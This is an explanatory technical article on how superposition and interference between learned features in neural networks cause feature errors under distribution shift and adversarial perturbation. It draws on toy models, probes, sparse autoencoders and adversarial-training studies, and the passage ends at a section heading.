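# Where the learned features of neural networks fail under distribution shift and adversarial inputs

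## Features inside a network and the errors they can make

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps. Nobody decides by hand what the intermediate results should mean, but some of them track recognisable properties. For example, one quantity inside an image classifier rises when the picture contains a dog's snout, and one inside a language model rises when the text is in French. Researchers call these internal representations features. A feature can be wrong by being active when the property is absent or inactive when it is present. Such errors matter to anyone who wants to understand or supervise a network through its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of work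 and lists safety guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs on which a model was evaluated as one of the main uses of this work.

### Activations, directions and readouts

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and transforms it into a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is called its activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. This space has 512 dimensions near the end of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and 4,096 in the language model Llama 3 8B.

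Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation for each token. Attention modules, which bring in information from other tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptrons, which transform each token's activation separately. Both add their results to the activation, so at any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

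Some features correspond to a single neuron, which is one entry of the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the early layers of an image classifier that respond to curves and to little else. But many neurons, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions in the whole activation space. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. On this view, every feature has a fixed direction, and an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. A feature's strength may depend on the input in a very complicated way, even though the features combine by simple addition.

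To read a feature, one projects the activation onto the feature's direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result is a single number, the readout, which a threshold turns into a yes or no.

Researchers don't yet know how much of a real network fits this picture. Barez and colleagues find good support for the claim that some concepts have directions, and considerable evidence against the stronger claim that all of them do. Some representations span several dimensions or curve through the space. A model may also represent a concept in other places besides a single direction. For example, researchers can push a model towards or away from refusing a request by moving its activations along one direction, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. A "localised" feature in a paper may therefore be a neuron, a direction, a small subspace or a whole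 layer. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" without insisting on any of them.

### Superposition and interference

A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and networks often need more directions than they have dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 image classes from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the directions to overlap.

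For two directions of length one, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them: 0 at a right angle, 1 when they coincide, −1 when they point opposite ways. Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i (many papers call this the feature's activation) and vᵢ for its direction. The activation is then the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and projecting it onto vⱼ gives

readout of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), where the sum runs over every other feature i.

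The first term is the quantity we want. The second is interference from other active features whose directions are not at right angles to vⱼ.

Interference does little harm on most inputs, because any one input has few of the possible properties and so most of the aᵢ are zero. Networks can also filter out interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the usual mechanism, in which the network learns to subtract a fixed amount from each readout and sets any negative result to zero. This removes small spurious readouts and slightly reduces large genuine ones. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks in which superposition appeared once the features were rare enough.

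The filter works only while the sum stays small. Suppose a network treats a property as present when the readout exceeds 0.3, and the property is actually absent, so aⱼ is 0. Suppose also that 100 unrelated features are each weakly active, at 0.1, and that each overlaps the target by 0.05, which corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. Each feature adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the readout, but all 100 add 0.5. This exceeds the threshold, so the network treats the absent property as present.

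In this worst-case example, every overlap has the same sign, and the total equals the maximum implied by a bound in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). That maximum is the number of active features times their greatest strength times the largest overlap. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the total would typically be around 0.05, a sixth of the threshold. The danger of an input therefore depends less on how many features are active than on whether their contributions have the same sign.

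Interference can also hide a property. If the 100 features have overlaps of −0.05 instead, a target present with strength 0.6 reads as 0.1. Shi and colleagues consider an even smaller case, in which two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's. Either feature alone is legible, as a positive or negative number, but when both are present at full strength they cancel to zero and both read as absent. If each occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², which is very small for rare features.

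Superposition remains a widely held hypothesis about large language models. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it, because this can also happen without superposition. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere.

### Two ways to find a feature

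The formula assumes that somebody knows the directions. In a trained network they have to be estimated, and two methods dominate.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a network's activations to detect a concept chosen in advance. The researcher records a layer's activations on labeled inputs and fits the direction and threshold that best separate inputs with the property from those without it. The researcher then treats the fitted direction as the feature's direction and the probe's score as its readout. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high score on fresh inputs shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it, so Shi and colleagues put a successful probe near the bottom of their six-level scale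 of claims about features. A low score does not prove that the information is missing, because a nonlinear readout may still recover it. For the two features that share one dimension, no linear readout explains more than half of the variance in either, but a readout that cuts off negative values is nearly perfect when both are rare.

A sparse autoencoder is a small two-part network trained without labels. The first part converts an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, with one number for each direction in a large learned dictionary. The second part rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary directions, each weighted by its number. Training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping the number of non-zero entries small. The dictionary for a single layer can contain as many as a million directions. After training, someone reads the texts on which a given entry is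 most active and names it, for example "harmful requests". *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) treats such an entry as a candidate for study rather than a guaranteed concept, which is sensible because there are doubts about how reliably the method recovers what the network being studied represents.

### Feature errors and output errors

A feature error is a readout that indicates a property is present when it is absent, or absent when it is present. To establish an error, a researcher must know, independently of the readout, whether the property was present. This condition is easy to violate. If "harmful requests" is merely a name for whatever activates a dictionary entry, a mismatch can only be a poorly chosen name, not a feature error.

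Synthetic data gives the cleanest labels because the experimenter decides which properties each example has. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, matches each sparse autoencoder entry to its closest true feature, and scores the entry as a detector of that feature. False alarms lower precision, the share of the entry's firings in which the feature was present, while misses lower recall, the share of the feature's appearances on which the entry fires.

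With real text, someone has to judge whether a passage has the property a feature is supposed to detect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new passages resembling those that activate a given feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that had looked clearly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages. A failure to fire counts as a miss only if the new passage really had the property, so blinded human raters compared the new passages with the originals. They found 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its known examples, against 83% of the passages that did activate it. This comparison directly tests whether the misses are real, but it covered only 62 failed passages. A rare feature may also track a particular wording, in which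 case it is right not to fire on a paraphrase.

Poor concept labels can ruin a test of a network's features. Opsahl and Antun (2024) note in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* that a popular dataset of bird photographs gives all images of one species the same concept labels, so a picture may have a label for the bird's belly even when the belly is out of sight. A network's prediction that differs from such a label may well be correct.

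An error in a feature is also different from an error in the network's final output, and either can occur without the other.

A network can represent a feature correctly and still give the wrong output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if a conclusion followed from some premises. They used 1,200 questions and made half of the conclusions invalid with a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations, tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that used only word overlap. Most of the information was still present in the model's output scores, where the gap between YES and NO separated the conclusions with an AUROC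 of 0.89. But every gap fell on the YES side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

The same researchers warn against assuming this pattern holds everywhere. When models write free-form answers, ten surface characteristics of the text predict correctness at least as well as a probe does, so no hidden feature is needed to explain the probe's accuracy. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that in models that take both images and text, probes could tell which items belonged in the correct solution more accurately than they could predict whether the model's answer would be right, so being able to read the parts of a solution from a model does not show that it will answer correctly.

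In a second, weaker example, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when asked to count ten repetitions of "apple". In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) used a probe to recover the true count from the residual stream almost perfectly. He traced the 8 to one late multilayer perceptron, and switching that component off changed the answer. But the probe result rests on 13 prompts in which count and prompt length rise together, so the probe may partly be measuring length.

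Conversely, a feature can be wrong while the output stays the same. This is easiest to see in a concept bottleneck model, an image classifier that first scores a fixed list of named concepts, such as wing colour or bone spurs, and then computes its answer from those scores. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, looked for tiny image changes that would erase a concept without changing the predicted class. In models without a defence, they succeeded for 44 to 67% of the targeted concepts, across handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays. With such changes, a doctor reading the X-ray model's concepts could see a bone spur appear or vanish while the overall severity grade stayed the same.

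Opsahl and Antun reversed the attack, changing the predicted class while keeping every predicted concept the same. This worked on 27 to 36% of synthetic images of geometric shapes, where the models had learned the concepts well. It worked on 57% of bird images, but the models had barely learned the bird concepts, so keeping them fixed means little. Output accuracy is therefore a poor measure of feature accuracy, because a model can get either the output or the features wrong while getting the other right.

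### Inputs unlike the training data

A network learns from examples drawn from some range of inputs, and inputs from that range are called in-distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between those inputs and the ones it receives later, which are called out-of-distribution. Different kinds of shift test features in different ways.

- Corrupted inputs keep their labels and lose quality: noise or blur in a photograph, misspelled words in a text. A sound feature should give much the same readout as before.
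- New classes are kinds of thing that training never included. A classifier that knows only horses and dogs has no correct answer for a zebra. "Striped" is still true of the picture, though, so a feature error remains well defined where an output error is not.
- Broken correlations occur when two properties that went together in training come apart. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, the "cow" feature may partly be a grass feature, and a cow on a beach will expose it.
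- New combinations put familiar properties together in an unfamiliar way, such as a red circle for a network that has met only red squares and blue circles. Each feature may be right on its own and still suffer interference from a partner that was never active alongside it.

An adversarial perturbation differs from all of these because someone searches for it. It is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err while the correct answer stays the same. "Small" means within a fixed limit, commonly on how much any pixel may change or on the length of the whole change, taken as a vector. This limit does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, so that needs a separate check. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the true class after each attack in their synthetic task, but researchers working with photographs generally rely on the change being too slight to alter what the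 picture shows.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent. It calculates how changing each number in the input would affect the network's training error, then shifts the input a small step in the direction that raises the error. If the step exceeds the allowed perturbation size, the method moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this process, often for dozens of steps and from several starting points. A harmful perturbation may exist even if the search fails to find one.

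The search can also target a feature's readout instead of the final answer, as Sinha and colleagues did with their concepts. Gorton and Lewis describe how such an attack would exploit superposition by activating each of the interfering features by a negligible amount, with signs chosen so that the contributions add up, as in the 100-feature example. Ordinary inputs would rarely meet these conditions by chance, but an attacker can search for inputs that do.

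## Which inputs overlapping features should get wrong in theory

In a simple enough network, a formula gives the most harmful perturbation, so an attacker does not need to search for it. Stevinson and colleagues derive this formula for a network with two linear steps. First, an encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix Wₑ to produce a short activation h. Input i writes to h along the direction vᵢ, which is column i of Wₑ. The network then scores each class j by projecting h onto a class direction wⱼ and picks the class with the highest score. These scores are readouts, but the direction that writes a feature may now differ from the direction that reads it.

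### The best attack on a linear network

Suppose the network picks class j and an attacker wants class k. The attacker has to raise the margin, which is k's score minus j's, above zero. Adding a perturbation δ to the input moves the activation by Wₑδ, which changes the margin by

(wₖ − wⱼ) · Wₑδ = δ · g, where g = Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

The product δ · g equals the length of δ times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them. If the attacker can choose any δ of length at most ε, the product is largest when δ has length ε and points along g. The best attack is therefore proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) and raises the margin by ε times the length of g (Proposition 1 of the paper).

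Entry i of g is vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ), the overlap between input i's direction and the direction that separates the two classes. The attack changes each input in proportion to this overlap, so it may change inputs with nonzero overlap that are unrelated to either class. If the limit applies to each input separately, as it often does for pixels, the best attack changes every input with nonzero overlap by the full limit, and the overlap determines only the sign of the change.

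A small example shows how this produces an error. Four features share two dimensions and point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each entry of the input x is the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest entry. The network writes and reads each feature along the same direction. For x = (1, 0.5, 0, 0.3), the activation is (1 − 0, 0.5 − 0.3) = (1, 0.2), and the network correctly picks the first class. To make it pick the second, an attacker pushes the activation along w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1), where w₁ and w₂ are the directions of the first two features. The dot products of the four feature directions with (−1, 1) are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the attacker adds 0.21 × (−1, 1, 1, −1) to x.

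| Class | Input before | Readout before | Input after | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | 0.21 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.09 | −0.62 |

The first input is still the largest, so the true class has not changed, but the network now picks the second. Half of the 0.84 change in the margin came from the third and fourth inputs, which don't affect whether the first input is larger than the second. A step of just over 0.20 flips the network's answer, but the true class changes only at 0.25, so any step between those sizes is a successful attack.

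If the four directions were at right angles, which requires four dimensions, each readout would equal its input. The best attack would change only the first two inputs, and the network's answer would flip exactly when the correct answer did. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts on trained networks of this kind.

The derivation assumes a linear network and known directions, but not sparse inputs. The formula gives the best direction for raising one class's margin over another, but a third class may overtake both. It also ignores limits on the input, such as values that cannot fall below zero, and does not show whether the true class stays the same. In a deep nonlinear network, g becomes a gradient that varies from input to input, so the formula holds only for very small changes to the input.

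### Which measurements of the geometry matter

Proposition 2 concerns networks whose directions are rotated or reflected copies of each other. If Q is the rotation or reflection, the second network has encoder QWₑ and class directions Qwⱼ, so its best attack is proportional to WₑᵀQᵀQ(wₖ − wⱼ). Since QᵀQ is the identity, this is the same attack as before. Two networks can therefore share every best attack even if their individual activations look entirely different. This is one possible explanation for why an attack built on one network often works on another, provided that training led both to the same angles.

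Effective dimension alone is not enough to predict an attack, because it limits how the features can be arranged but the overlaps between them determine which inputs the attack changes. Stevinson and colleagues compare two three-class networks that both use all of a two-dimensional space, with the first two classes along (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one network, the third class points halfway between them, and the best attack from the first class to the second does not change the third input. In the other, the third class points along (1, −1), and the same attack changes the third input more than either of the others.

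The angle between two features may not show whether they interfere, because a network may read a feature along a different direction from the one that writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example in which a "cat" feature writes along (1, 0) and a "happy" feature writes along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. Reading "cat" along (1, −1) and "happy" along (0, 1) recovers both exactly, because each reading direction is at right angles to the other feature's writing direction. The paper also constructs layers in which all the writing directions are nearly parallel and linear readouts still work. Such layouts need long vectors. When every vector has length close to one, accurate readouts force different features close to right angles. Someone who wants to predict errors from geometry should therefore measure the overlap between one feature's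 reading direction and another's writing direction.

### How many active features a readout can tolerate

Interference also limits readouts on inputs that aren't adversarial. Under the worst-case bound of Shi and colleagues, if s features are active at strengths of up to 1, keeping every readout within a given tolerance requires overlaps smaller than that tolerance divided by s. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so doubling the number of active features requires four times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readouts that work on every combination of s features require this nearly quadratic growth in dimensions.

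Typical combinations of active features need far fewer dimensions than the worst case. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers one set of s active features, chosen before the directions are drawn at random. Their contributions then have random signs and mostly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of s, and the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to s. For 10 active features out of 10,000, with a tolerance of 0.5, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 1,160 dimensions. The construction by Garg and colleagues uses about 18,400 to cover every set of ten. A layer with 4,096 dimensions falls between these figures, so a linear readout could be correct for almost every ordinary combination and still fail on some.

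Noise in the activation reduces how much interference the network can tolerate. If noise and interference are independent, their variances add, so the network should fail on a blurred photograph that activates many features before it fails on a sharp one that activates as many or a blurred one that activates few. The main weakness of Vompa's argument is that it assumes random feature directions. Training places directions according to which features occur together, so the cancellation the argument relies on may not happen in a trained network.

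### Recovery with and without noise

A nonlinear decoder can tolerate more overlap than a set of separate projections. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from a short list of their weighted sums. Here the long list is the feature strengths and the short list is the activation. The decoder looks for a small set of features that reproduces the whole activation. With suitable directions, the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, even in the worst case. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a million features with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear readouts. Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so only the size of the gap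 is informative.

The simplest recovery guarantee uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between any two feature directions. Without noise, recovery is exact when fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) features are active, a classical result that appears in the sensor-network paper *Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*. The higher the coherence, the sparser an input must be for this guarantee to apply.

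The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the lowest possible coherence of n directions in d dimensions as √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For ResNet-18, which has 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.031, so the guarantee covers at most 16 active features. In the four-feature example, opposite directions give a coherence of 1, and the guarantee covers nothing. Decoders often succeed with many more active features than the guarantee covers, because it assumes that every overlap is as bad as the worst one.

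Real activations are unlikely to meet the noiseless condition. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models use "lossy" superposition, in which noise and imperfect decoding make overlaps harmful. For example, suppose two features are θ degrees apart. To read one with no interference from the other, the reading direction has to be at right angles to the other feature, and it needs a length of 1/sin θ to recover the first feature at full strength. That length is 1 at 90 degrees and about 5.8 at 10 degrees. The extra length does no harm without noise, but with noise it makes the error at 10 degrees up to 5.8 times as large.

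*Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) shows that, in the noisy case, a standard sparse decoder never reports an absent feature if fewer than 1/(3μ) features are active. Its error on each feature's strength is then below about 4.22 times the maximum length of the noise vector. The decoder may still miss a feature weaker than this error bound.

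A corrupted input should do much less damage than an adversarial one that disturbs the activation by the same amount. An adversary can place the whole disturbance along the directions of the active features, where even a decoder that knows which features are active cannot remove it. Random noise spreads over every dimension, so most of it misses those directions. With 10 active features in 512 dimensions and low enough coherence, random noise gives that decoder an expected squared error of at most 3% of the total noise power.

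Coherence measures only the pair of features that overlap most in a layer, and that pair may be irrelevant to a particular input. Lu and colleagues therefore use a local version. For each feature relevant to an input, they add up the absolute values of its overlaps with the other relevant features, then keep the largest sum. The number of dimensions sufficient for reliable recovery rises with this sum, and they use it to build a score to predict which combinations a language model will get wrong.

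They also show that if the direction used for a linear readout is off by at most η, the extra error is at most η times the length of the activation. Two features at full strength give an activation of length 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point the same way, so overlap raises this limit by at most 41% for a pair. That is a modest increase, and an upper limit does not show that the error occurs.

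All these recovery results assume that features combine linearly, that few are active at once, and that the decoder has access to their directions. Nobody has shown that a transformer's later layers decode this way.

### Why unfamiliar combinations should fail first

To predict failures under distribution shift, we also need to know which overlaps a network will learn. Training discourages an overlap only if it causes errors on the training data. Take two features that overlap by −c, with a readout that sets negative results to zero. When one is present alone at full strength, the other reads −c, which the readout correctly sets to zero. When both are present, each reads 1 − c instead of 1. If they appear together in a share p of the training inputs, the overlap adds an average squared error of pc² to each readout, which is zero if they never appear together.

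A network with too few dimensions for its features should therefore assign its most strongly opposed directions to features that rarely occur together in training. When a shift brings these features together, each weakens the other's signal. This causes an error in the four-feature network even without an attacker. The input (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) gives the activation (0.3, 0.5), so the network picks the second class although the first has the most evidence. If the first and third features never occurred together in training, no training example would have exposed the problem.

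False alarms can arise in the same way. With a threshold of 0.3, a feature can safely overlap by 0.2 with each of two others as long as those two are never active together. If both are active at full strength while the feature is absent, they push its readout to 0.4, which is above the threshold.

Probes can have the same weakness. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' smallest case, training inputs combine feature 1 with feature 2, or feature 2 with feature 3, and test inputs combine feature 1 with feature 3. The probe has to detect whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. Suppose the three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A probe that gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and ignores feature 2 must give feature 3 a weight of −1. This causes no errors in training, where feature 3 appears only when feature 1 is absent. On the test pair, the probe's output is the strength of feature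 1 minus the strength of feature 3. If those strengths are 0.9 and 0.6, the output is 0.3, and the probe misses feature 1. No linear probe can be right on all three pairs, because it would have to be at right angles to both feature 2 and feature 3, and no direction in the plane is.

The activation still contains the information. If at most two features are active and their strengths cannot be negative, only features 1 and 3 could have produced this activation, so a nonlinear decoder that knows the directions recovers both. In simulations with 50 to 10,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that decoding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations. When the method had to learn the directions from data, it fell behind ordinary linear probes as the number of features grew. So new combinations can still be read despite superposition, and the failures come from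 readouts fitted to familiar combinations and from the difficulty of finding the true directions.

Features that often occur together can also overlap heavily. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network may represent such features in similar directions so that their interference helps. Suppose two features always occur together in training and share one dimension, and the network writes and reads each with weight 1/√2. Each readout is then the average of the two features' strengths. If both features have strength 1, both readouts are 1. If one has strength 1 and the other is absent, both readouts are 0.5, so the network understates the present feature and reports the absent one as partly present.

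This arrangement can reconstruct the data with smaller weights, so it is more common in networks trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer lines up properly with the signal when correlations in the test data differ from those in training. The word "December" can strengthen the readout for "Christmas", but Vompa notes that a model may have to recover an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" without such help.

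New pairs should therefore fail first only among features that the network gave opposing directions because they rarely occurred together. Among features that it gave similar directions because they usually occurred together, the risky input contains one feature without the other. The size of the overlap alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the score that Lu and colleagues use ignores its sign. A prediction about a particular shift must also account for how often the features occurred together in training.

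### Feature contamination

Extra dimensions would relieve interference, but they would not prevent a failure that *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes for features that are all at right angles. In the paper's model, each input is a sum of core features, whose sign gives the label (+1 or −1), and background features, whose strengths are independent of the label. Background strengths lie between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 after the shift, while the core features stay the same. The network has one layer of neurons, each of which projects the input onto its weights and outputs zero if the result is negative.

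The network learns the background features even though they do not help it predict the label. When a neuron's output counts towards the label +1, training adds to its weights a small multiple of each +1 input that activates it, and subtracts a small multiple of each −1 input that does. Core features have opposite signs in the two classes, so both changes strengthen them. Background features look the same in both classes, so the changes would cancel if both classes activated the neuron equally often. But the neuron soon responds to nearly all +1 inputs and almost no −1 inputs, so the subtractions nearly stop and the background features accumulate in the weights.

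Suppose such a neuron has weight 1 on a core feature and 0.5 on each of three background features. When the core feature is at 1 and the background features are at 0.8, its weighted sum is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. After the shift, the background features are at −0.8 and the sum becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero even though the core feature is still present. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained network's expected loss becomes very small on data like the training data but stays large after the shift. They also prove that a linear network avoids the problem, because every input then contributes to training and the changes to the background weights cancel.

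The proof relies on nonlinearity, unlike Proposition 1, which relies on linearity. Most features are active in every input, so the proof does not assume sparsity. It specifies the features in advance, although the network has to learn from the inputs alone. The failure comes from overlap between the neuron's weights and the background directions, which can't be seen from the angles between the features' own directions. Someone checking for this overlap would have to know which background features might shift.

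Evidence that this happens in deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained image networks to reproduce the activations of CLIP, a model that was pre-trained on a very large set of captioned images and copes well with many shifts. The copies performed about as well as CLIP on familiar images. On shifted versions of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary classifiers and CLIP. Misleading correlations in CLIP's activations cannot easily explain the remaining gap, because the copies should have inherited them. The copies' neurons also responded strongly to only a few classes each, as the theory requires. But a copy that matches CLIP on one set of images may still differ from it on others, so the gap could have another cause.

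In a more direct test, the researchers added red background pixels, unrelated to the label, to small photographs. Visualisations of the features that a network learned from these pictures differed clearly in colour from those of the features it learned from the originals. The researchers conjecture that pre-training on diverse data reduces contamination by making the network represent background features linearly rather than by removing them, but their evidence is only preliminary.

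## Toy networks where the experimenter sets the overlap

The most direct way to test these predictions is to build a network around a list of features chosen in advance. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2022, mainly to find out whether superposition happens at all. Each input to their network is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network multiplies this list, x, by a matrix W to get a much shorter activation h. It then tries to recover the list:

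x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Column i of W is the direction the network uses both to write feature i and to read it. Each output is therefore a readout of one feature, after the offset and ReLU, and the experimenter can compare it with the feature's true strength.

Sparsity controls the overlap. When inputs contain few zeros, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, giving each its own dimension. As inputs become sparser, it stores more features and their directions overlap. The squared length of a feature's column is close to 1 if the feature is stored and close to 0 if it is not, so the sum of the squared lengths divided by the number of dimensions gives the number of stored features per dimension. This number stays at 2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the features form pairs that point in exactly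 opposite directions. At other sparsity levels, they form triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra.

### The first link to adversarial attacks

Row i of the matrix WᵀW lists the overlaps between feature i and every feature, including itself. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is 1 followed by zeros. With superposition, small positive and negative numbers replace the zeros, and each one lets an attacker change the readout through another input. As in the linear case, the best attack on a readout is proportional to its row, and it changes the readout by the length of the attack times the length of the row.

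The length of the row depends on how crowded the features are. If all the directions have length one and are spread evenly through the space, the squared length of each row equals the number of features per dimension. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that number is 5, so an attack can move a readout √5 (about 2.2) times as far as it could without superposition.

Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks up to a tenth as long as the average input. Searching for attacks by gradient descent worked poorly, because on very sparse inputs the cut-off holds most outputs at zero, where the gradient vanishes. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, as the row lengths would suggest. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial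 examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

### Thirty networks at different levels of sparsity

Gorton and Lewis studied the question with 30 networks of the same kind, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units. The share of features active in an input ranged from 100% in the densest data to 10% in the sparsest. Attacks were again a tenth as long as the average input. To make them, they added a little noise to each input to avoid vanishing gradients, then took a single step in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error.

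Some of the resulting error is unavoidable, because the attack changes the input and even a network without superposition would reproduce that change in its output. Gorton and Lewis therefore divided each network's vulnerability by that of the network trained on the densest data, which has no superposition.

Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip likely occurs because a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so the attacker has only one extra input to use. The cut-off at zero also removes any push that drives the partner's readout negative. The dip means that the number of features per dimension cannot predict vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others at the same ratio, which fits the theoretical point that the individual overlaps matter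 more than the number of dimensions.

With the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had calculated, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. This is less impressive than it looks, because a single setting, sparsity, drove both quantities in all 30 networks.

Each network's test inputs were as sparse as its training inputs, so the networks differed in their test data as well as in their overlaps. Between the densest and the sparsest data, the average length of an input falls from about 5.8 to about 1.8, and the permitted attack shrinks in proportion. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the problem but argue that it should make them underestimate the effect, because sparser inputs leave more outputs at zero, where small perturbations have no effect. That is plausible, but attacking all 30 networks on the same inputs would be a better way to address the problem.

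### Training against attacks

Gorton and Lewis also changed superposition without changing the data, by training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs (adversarial training). At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable to attack and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the mean overlap between features. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary network but few in the adversarially trained one.

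This is weaker evidence than it may seem that overlap causes vulnerability, because adversarial training rewards robustness directly and can produce it in several ways at once. Many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so something else must also have changed.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for that change in the same toy model and found that adversarial training makes the network drop features. To see which features it drops, Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

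The settings make this result unsurprising. An attack in this experiment is around 1 unit long and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can always overwhelm it. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features at those levels. The dropped features appeared to overlap more with others, but their angles mean little because the network had shrunk their directions to a length below 0.01.

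The drop in overlap may not mean that the remaining features are better separated, because a network can also lower its average overlap by representing fewer features. Gorton and Lewis noticed that the arrangement of features looked strikingly similar before and after adversarial training, which fits this reading. The network resists attack partly by dropping the features that were easiest to attack. Anyone relying on the readouts will always miss a dropped feature, because its readout is nearly the same whether the property is present or absent.

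To remove superposition completely in this way, Elhage and colleagues had to train against very large attacks, with 80% of the input's norm. Outside the toy model, adversarial training may sometimes increase superposition instead. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in small image classifiers from the activity of sparse autoencoders. Adversarial training raised this number when the task was easy and the network had room to spare, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network narrow. Their estimate correlated at 0.94 with the known amount of superposition in toy models, but it can't be checked this way in real classifiers, where the true amount is unknown.

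### A task with a computable right answer

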